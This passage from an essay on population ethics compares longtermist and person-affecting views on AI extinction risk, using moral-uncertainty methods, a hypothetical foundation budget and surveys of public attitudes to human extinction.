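The shift may push the schools further apart on extinction. MacAskill expects the species to survive because people need very little. He estimates that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the Solar System's resources, so an AI system with even a slight reason to keep some humans would lose almost nothing by doing so. But if it spared only ten million people, the species would continue while more than 99.8% of the people now alive would be dead. A longtermist may regard this as a question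 about who controls the future, but for a presentist it is almost as bad as extinction.

MacAskill's factual claim is also disputed. Tristan Katz replied that there are compelling arguments for expecting extinction if humans lose control, whereas MacAskill thinks the species would have perhaps an 80% or greater chance of lasting beyond 2100. This disagreement matters to presentists mainly because it affects how many deaths to expect. Several causes in the survey, including space governance, would do little for anyone alive today.

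### Whether the philosophy changes anything

Alexander argued in 2022 that longtermism rarely leads to different decisions from careful thinking about the next hundred years. If AI might kill you and everyone you know, you don't need a theory about the distant future to want to prevent that. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise holds that existential risk seems important even without a grand philosophy.

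Alexander describes a case in which the schools disagree. In it, we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, a person who ignores future generations should be indifferent, while a longtermist should prevent the war. But he had to choose the numbers to produce this result, and he doubts that such choices often arise. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world would save about 7,000 present lives on average, and good charities could save that many for around $30 million. He thinks $30 million spent on existential risk would probably reduce the chance of the world ending by much more than one in a million.

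This may be true of the best opportunities, but not of every serious proposal. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $400 billion and cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That comes to $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, or $80 million on the estimate they find more plausible. Both figures are well above Alexander's $30 million, though the comparison is rough because they count any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, even if it doesn't cause extinction. A longtermist donor could reasonably prefer the whole package to bednets, but a donor who cares only about saving present lives could not.

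The two schools would also stop funding risk reduction at different points. In the earlier case, the first percentage point of extinction risk costs $10 billion to remove, each further point costs three times as much, and a donor who counts only present people switches to bednets after the fourth. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ possible future people, removing the ninth point would still cost only 66 cents per expected life, but that point alone would cost $66 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. No government would spend that, so politics and competing needs would end the programme long before the total view implied stopping.

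The views also differ on how much present people should give up to reduce risk. Suppose a testing rule delays a medical AI system, and 300,000 people die whom the system would have saved. The table shows how large a reduction in risk would justify the delay under each view. It considers extinction and, separately, a permanent regime that halves the welfare of everyone alive now and of 10¹⁶ later people. These later people are different from those who would have lived without the regime. For simplicity, the table treats halving someone's welfare as half as bad as losing their life.

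| Danger that the rule reduces | Presentism | Wide view with the asymmetry | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 33 billion |
| Permanent bad regime | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 17 billion | 1 in 17 billion |

All three views could support the rule if it cut either risk by one in a thousand. If it cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, only the total view would support it. If it instead cut the risk of the bad regime by one in a million, the wide view would support it too. People who disagree about the philosophy can therefore back the same rule and still disagree about how strict it should be.

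A sceptic might answer that real budgets don't follow any theory this closely. A comment under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* notes that the effective altruism movement spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined, which neither school would recommend if it followed its reasoning to its conclusion. This is some evidence that habits and compromises affect budgets more than population ethics does. It also makes past spending a poor guide to whether the schools would still agree if one of them set the budget.

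In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill accepts that people should take catastrophic risks much more seriously even if they care only about the next 20 years. But he thinks agreement between the schools is fragile and could end as more money arrives or the evidence changes. He compares it to persuading people to eat less meat for their health. They may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because one cow provides as much meat as many chickens.

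Something similar could happen with AI. If progress slowed and the danger seemed remote, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave, while longtermists would still have work to do. Or people who don't share longtermist values might learn how powerful AI could become, decide that the risk was small compared with a very long and happy life, and campaign to build it faster. MacAskill described that possibility in 2022 and thought the view was already common in Silicon Valley. In Bostrom's 2026 models, someone who counts only present people can reach much the same conclusion even when the risk is large.

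## How to act when unsure which school is right

Ruth runs a foundation with $9 million to spend. After reading the arguments on both sides, she has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 20% in the total view and 80% in a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today. Her uncertainty is moral, so learning more facts about AI would not remove it. She also has to spend the money before philosophers agree.

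| Use of $9 million | Present lives saved | Future lives added in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 2,000 | None |
| AI safety work that cuts the risk of extinction by one in five million | 1,600 | 2 billion |
| A refuge that raises the chance of a long future by one in two million | Almost none | 5 billion |

The bednets save a life for $4,500. The figures for the other two projects are invented, on the assumption that 10¹⁶ people could live after us. Ruth can also divide the money, and each project then achieves proportionally less. The refuge is best and the bednets are worst on the total view, and the order is reversed on the person-affecting view.

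Ruth could act on the view she finds most credible and buy bednets. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), object that if your favourite theory has only 10% of your credence, this rule can make you choose an option that you are 90% sure is much worse. The result also depends on how you count theories. If Ruth divides her 80% credence in the person-affecting view equally among five versions of it, each gets 16%, and the total view becomes her favourite even though her credence in it has not changed.

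### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong a reason the theory gives for choosing it. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, Ruth multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. People usually deal with uncertainty about facts in the same way.

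If saving a present life is worth the same on both views, bednets score 2,000, AI safety scores about 400 million (20% of 2 billion), and the refuge scores 1 billion. Ruth should therefore build the refuge, although she is 80% sure that it is almost worthless. She should still build it even if her credence in the total view were only one in a million.

Greaves and Ord show that this happens systematically. In one of their examples, seven billion present people each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Their total sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives. If humanity would last another million years after avoiding extinction, with seven billion people in each century, 70 trillion people would live later, and the sacrifice adds 700 million of those lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is 693 million lives,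 which is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. Present people should therefore make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

On the total view, the stakes grow without limit as the number of possible future people increases, while on a view that counts only present or necessary people, they cannot exceed those people's own welfare. Greaves and Ord say that the total view therefore overpowers its rivals when the future is large enough, however little credence someone gives it.

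They add a qualification about critical-level views. On these views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level, and makes the world worse if its welfare is below that level. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 50 should act like someone with 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 10. If future lives were likely to have a welfare of 5, their great number would count against humanity's survival.

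### When bad lives are possible

Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory opposing the total view could also have stakes that grow without limit. But they set aside theories that leave some outcomes unranked or rank them in a circle, which excludes several versions of the procreation asymmetry. Views that include the asymmetry can also have unlimited stakes, because a future could contain any number of bad lives.

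Suppose Ruth gives 80% credence to a view that includes the asymmetry. Suppose also that in one possible future, 4 × 10¹⁵ digital minds have lives as bad as an ordinary life is good, and that a fourth project would lower the chance of that future by one in two million. Preventing this misery is worth 2 billion lives on both views. The refuge is worth 5 billion on the total view, but nothing on the other view if all the lives it adds are good. Weighted by Ruth's credences, the fourth project scores 2 billion and the refuge scores 1 billion.

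The asymmetry can also count against the refuge. On a strict version, one person's happiness can never make up for another's misery. Suppose Ruth gives the total view 20% credence and the strict asymmetry 80%, and one future life in six is as bad as the others are good. For each life added, the total view then contributes 0.2 × (5/6 − 1/6), or about 0.13, in favour of the refuge, and the strict asymmetry contributes 0.8 × 1/6, the same amount, against it. If more than one life in six would be bad, Ruth should reject the refuge however many people would live, because both considerations grow with the population. Large numbers therefore don't always favour the total view. However, Mogensen's argument that adding a miserable person along with a happy one need not make the world worse is a good reason to give the strict version much less than 80% credence.

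### Whether the theories share a scale

These calculations assume that saving a present life is worth the same on each view, but the views don't require this. Greaves and Ord give the example of a choice between four people at welfare 50 and sixteen people at welfare 25. The sixteen are better by 200 on the total view, while the four are better by 25 on the average view, which ranks populations by average welfare. Someone with 50% credence in each view should apparently choose the sixteen. But the average view's units are arbitrary, and if we multiply all its values by a million, the same person should choose the four. Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between theories are meaningless. If they are right, Ruth can't calculate expected choiceworthiness at all.

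The total view and the person-affecting view have more in common than those two. Both have the same account of what makes a present person's life go well and differ only on who else counts, so it is natural to give a present life the same value on both. Ruth could reply that a present life matters more on her preferred view than on the total view, but it would have to matter about 625,000 times as much for bednets to beat the refuge, which is hard to take seriously.

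Many people will still object that a theory which is probably false should not determine how the whole budget is spent just because it implies the highest stakes. Greaves and Ord accept this objection for absurd theories. For example, a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is extremely good should not lead anyone to do it. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, and multiplying the reward by the tiny chance that he is honest seems to favour giving him the wallet. However, they think acting on the total view is more like insuring your house, which is sensible even though the chance of losing it is well under 1%. They think an honest enquirer should probably give views like the total view at least 1% credence.

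This is a good reply about credence, but it doesn't address the chance of success. Ruth's credence in the total view is substantial, at 20%, but her refuge has only a one in two million chance of securing a long future, which is closer to the mugger case than to the insurance case. Greaves and Ord admit that it would not be unreasonable to treat their result as a refutation of the method.

### Splitting, bargaining and normalising

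Ruth could instead split the budget in proportion to her credence in each view, spending $7.2 million on bednets and $1.8 million on the refuge. This saves 1,600 present lives and adds 1 billion future lives in expectation. Neither view determines the whole budget, and she doesn't need a common scale to compare them. But the split is wasteful here, because spending all $9 million on AI safety would save as many present lives and add twice as many future ones. She also can't split a decision such as whether to license a dangerous AI system.

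A moral parliament avoids this waste. Ruth imagines 100 delegates, 20 for the total view and 80 for the person-affecting view, who bargain over the budget. If they fail to agree, a delegate drawn at random decides, because under majority rule the 80 would always win and have no reason to bargain. The draw gives a 20% chance of the refuge and an 80% chance of bednets, which in expectation is as good for each side as the split budget. Spending $6.75 million on AI safety and the rest on bednets would be better for both sides, saving 1,700 present lives and adding 1.5 billion future ones. Depending on how they bargain, they could agree on any share for AI safety between half and all of the budget. However, someone has to choose the parliament's rules, and different rules give different answers.

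Normalising still multiplies by credence, but first rescales the theories so that none has more at stake than another. The simplest method gives each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0.

| Option | Total view (20%) | Person-affecting view (80%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| AI safety | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Refuge | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Ruth should now buy bednets. If her credence in the total view were between a third and 57%, she should fund AI safety instead, and above 57% she should build the refuge.

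However, the scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose Ruth could also spend the money on something that would kill 18,000 present people. She would never do this, but adding it to the list makes it the worst option on the person-affecting view and moves the scores of the other three closer together. Bednets still score 1 on that view, but AI safety now scores 0.98 and the refuge 0.9. The weighted scores become 0.80 for bednets, 0.86 for AI safety and 0.92 for the refuge, so she should build the refuge. Scoring theories across all possible options would avoid this problem, but Greaves and Ord point out that the set of all possible options is hard to define precisely.

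All of these methods have serious problems. The parliament seems the most sensible for a donor like Ruth, because it leads her to look for projects that do well on both views, and she can find a reasonable compromise without knowing exactly how the delegates would bargain.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How much this choice matters depends partly on how much longtermism requires. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023), written for *Essays on Longtermism*, distinguishes two forms of the view.

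| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future | Perhaps only reducing existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
| Which decisions it affects | Large donations, choices of career and some policies | Nearly all decisions |
| How much it would spend | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Perhaps more than 50%, for decades |

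Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for longtermism supports only the minimal form. The case for the expansive form is more speculative. For example, a nutritious breakfast may make you more productive at work, which very slightly raises economic growth, and growth probably affects the far future, for better or worse. If the future is large enough, this tiny effect could matter more than whether you enjoy the breakfast. They find such reasoning suggestive but inconclusive.

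They assume the world now spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its output, on reducing existential risk, and that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. If an extra dollar for this work does 10 times as much good as a dollar for people in extreme poverty, the best level is about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave roughly $3,600 a year for each person to live on. They report that longtermists disagree about the ratio by at least this much.

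A person-affecting reader can accept most of what minimal longtermism recommends, but not its far-future reasons. If she thinks safety work does 30 times as much good for present people as cash for the very poor, the same model implies spending about 0.7% of world output. The figure would exceed 2% only if she put the ratio above about 80. She would reject much of expansive longtermism, such as hastening space settlement or investing money for philanthropists to spend centuries from now. Someone with a wide person-affecting view could accept more of it, because many everyday choices might affect how well later people live.

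Moral uncertainty does not always protect Ruth from the expansive form. If the ratio is 10,000 on the total view and zero on the person-affecting view, maximising expected choiceworthiness with a 20% credence in the total view lowers the ratio to 2,000. At that ratio, the best level of spending is still a third of world output.

Spending heavily on reducing extinction risk need not make present life miserable. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that the most direct safety measures may soon bring diminishing returns, and that the best ways to reduce risk could then be good government, education and prosperity. They find this somewhat more plausible than a future in which most people work on preventing extinction and live on rice and beans, partly because such demands would lead to burnout and conflict.

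### What people in fact judge

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which Shulman and Thornley cite, tested Parfit's belief about how most people compare extinction with near-extinction. The researchers asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and the researchers asked those who did whether the greater difference was between the first two outcomes or the last two. The table shows the share who chose the last two, and so judged extinction uniquely bad.

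| Sample | No prompt | Prompted to consider long-term consequences | Told that survivors would have a long and wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| 71 people whose top cause is existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, but their answers seem to depend as much on what they are thinking about as on any settled view about who counts. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the British figure rose from 23% to 47%. With no deaths to focus on, more people considered the loss of the future. The American figure rose only to 29%, which was not statistically significant.

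These questions don't isolate the value of a happy life, since extinction also ends art, science and everything else people care about. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied the question more directly in *Population ethical intuitions*, using nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On the whole, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they accepted neither neutrality nor the procreation asymmetry. The paper also describes an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15% of participants thought that a possible child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have it.

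People seem to give suffering more weight than happiness. In an experiment with 474 Americans, one group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they said about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. That may only be because torture is worse than love is good, so another experiment described happiness and suffering on a scale from −100 to +100. Participants required 72% to be happy when both states were extreme and 65% when both were mild.

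The answers also depend on how researchers ask. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a result in which people would press a button to create a new world only if it had about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one. Some of the judgements are hard to defend. Participants in the 2022 experiments preferred adding suffering people to a world that was even more miserable, because this raised average happiness. Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of that research, called it a strong start that needs further work.

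The most recent evidence comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In two American samples and one Chinese sample (579 people in total), 66% to 70% said that extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. When 185 Americans considered the issue on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

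The median American put the chance of extinction at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, so low estimates of the risk don't explain the low ranking. They said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction became the top priority. A 10- to 15-minute lesson in expected value did not change the priorities of those who took it. Giving priority to people already alive could explain the low ranking, but Coleman and colleagues did not examine this closely. They collected the data between July 2022 and March 2024, so the answers don't reflect the AI incidents and warnings of 2026.

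Ruth can't learn from surveys which view is correct, because most people could be wrong and many participants had probably never thought about these questions. But the findings weaken arguments that rely on what everyone supposedly finds obvious. If most people think it is good to create a happy person, defenders of neutrality can't call their view common sense. The evidence on whether most people think this is mixed. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint.

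### Whose interests governments serve

Ruth can act on her own moral views, but a minister spends other people's money. A lawyer who thinks famine relief matters more than her client's case may give away her fee but not her client's savings. If governments are their citizens' agents in the same way, a minister who accepts the total view should not tax citizens to secure future generations they have no wish to create.

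A government that serves only its present citizens takes a narrower view than person-affecting ethics, because it leaves out foreigners as well as future people. It still has good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test showed for the United States.

The comparison with a lawyer also has limits. A lawyer may not poison a neighbour's well to save her client money. Similarly, a government should not leave the next generation under a dictatorship to keep present taxes low. The next generation will be citizens too, and governments already sign treaties and borrow money on terms that will bind them. This is a good argument for protecting whoever lives later, but not for ensuring that more people will exist.

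Present citizens may also want their government to protect the future. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 185 Americans rated reasons why extinction would be bad, and the duty to protect future generations was among the reasons they supported most strongly. They also thought that the world should spend far more on reducing the risk, and their median answer was 11% of global income. A government that acted on these wishes would still serve the people who elected it. But the other American sample ranked preventing extinction below healthcare and education, which suggests that many people would object if the money came from hospitals or schools.

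Maximising expected choiceworthiness is harder to defend in politics than in private giving. Greaves and Ord mention that the approach could also apply to groups whose members disagree. If a legislature used it with shares of voters in place of credences, then in their example a minority of just over 1% who accepted the total view could commit everyone to the 0.1% sacrifice. Bargaining among elected representatives gives such a minority some influence without letting it decide everything. But children and people not yet born have no votes, so their interests depend on how much today's voters care about them.
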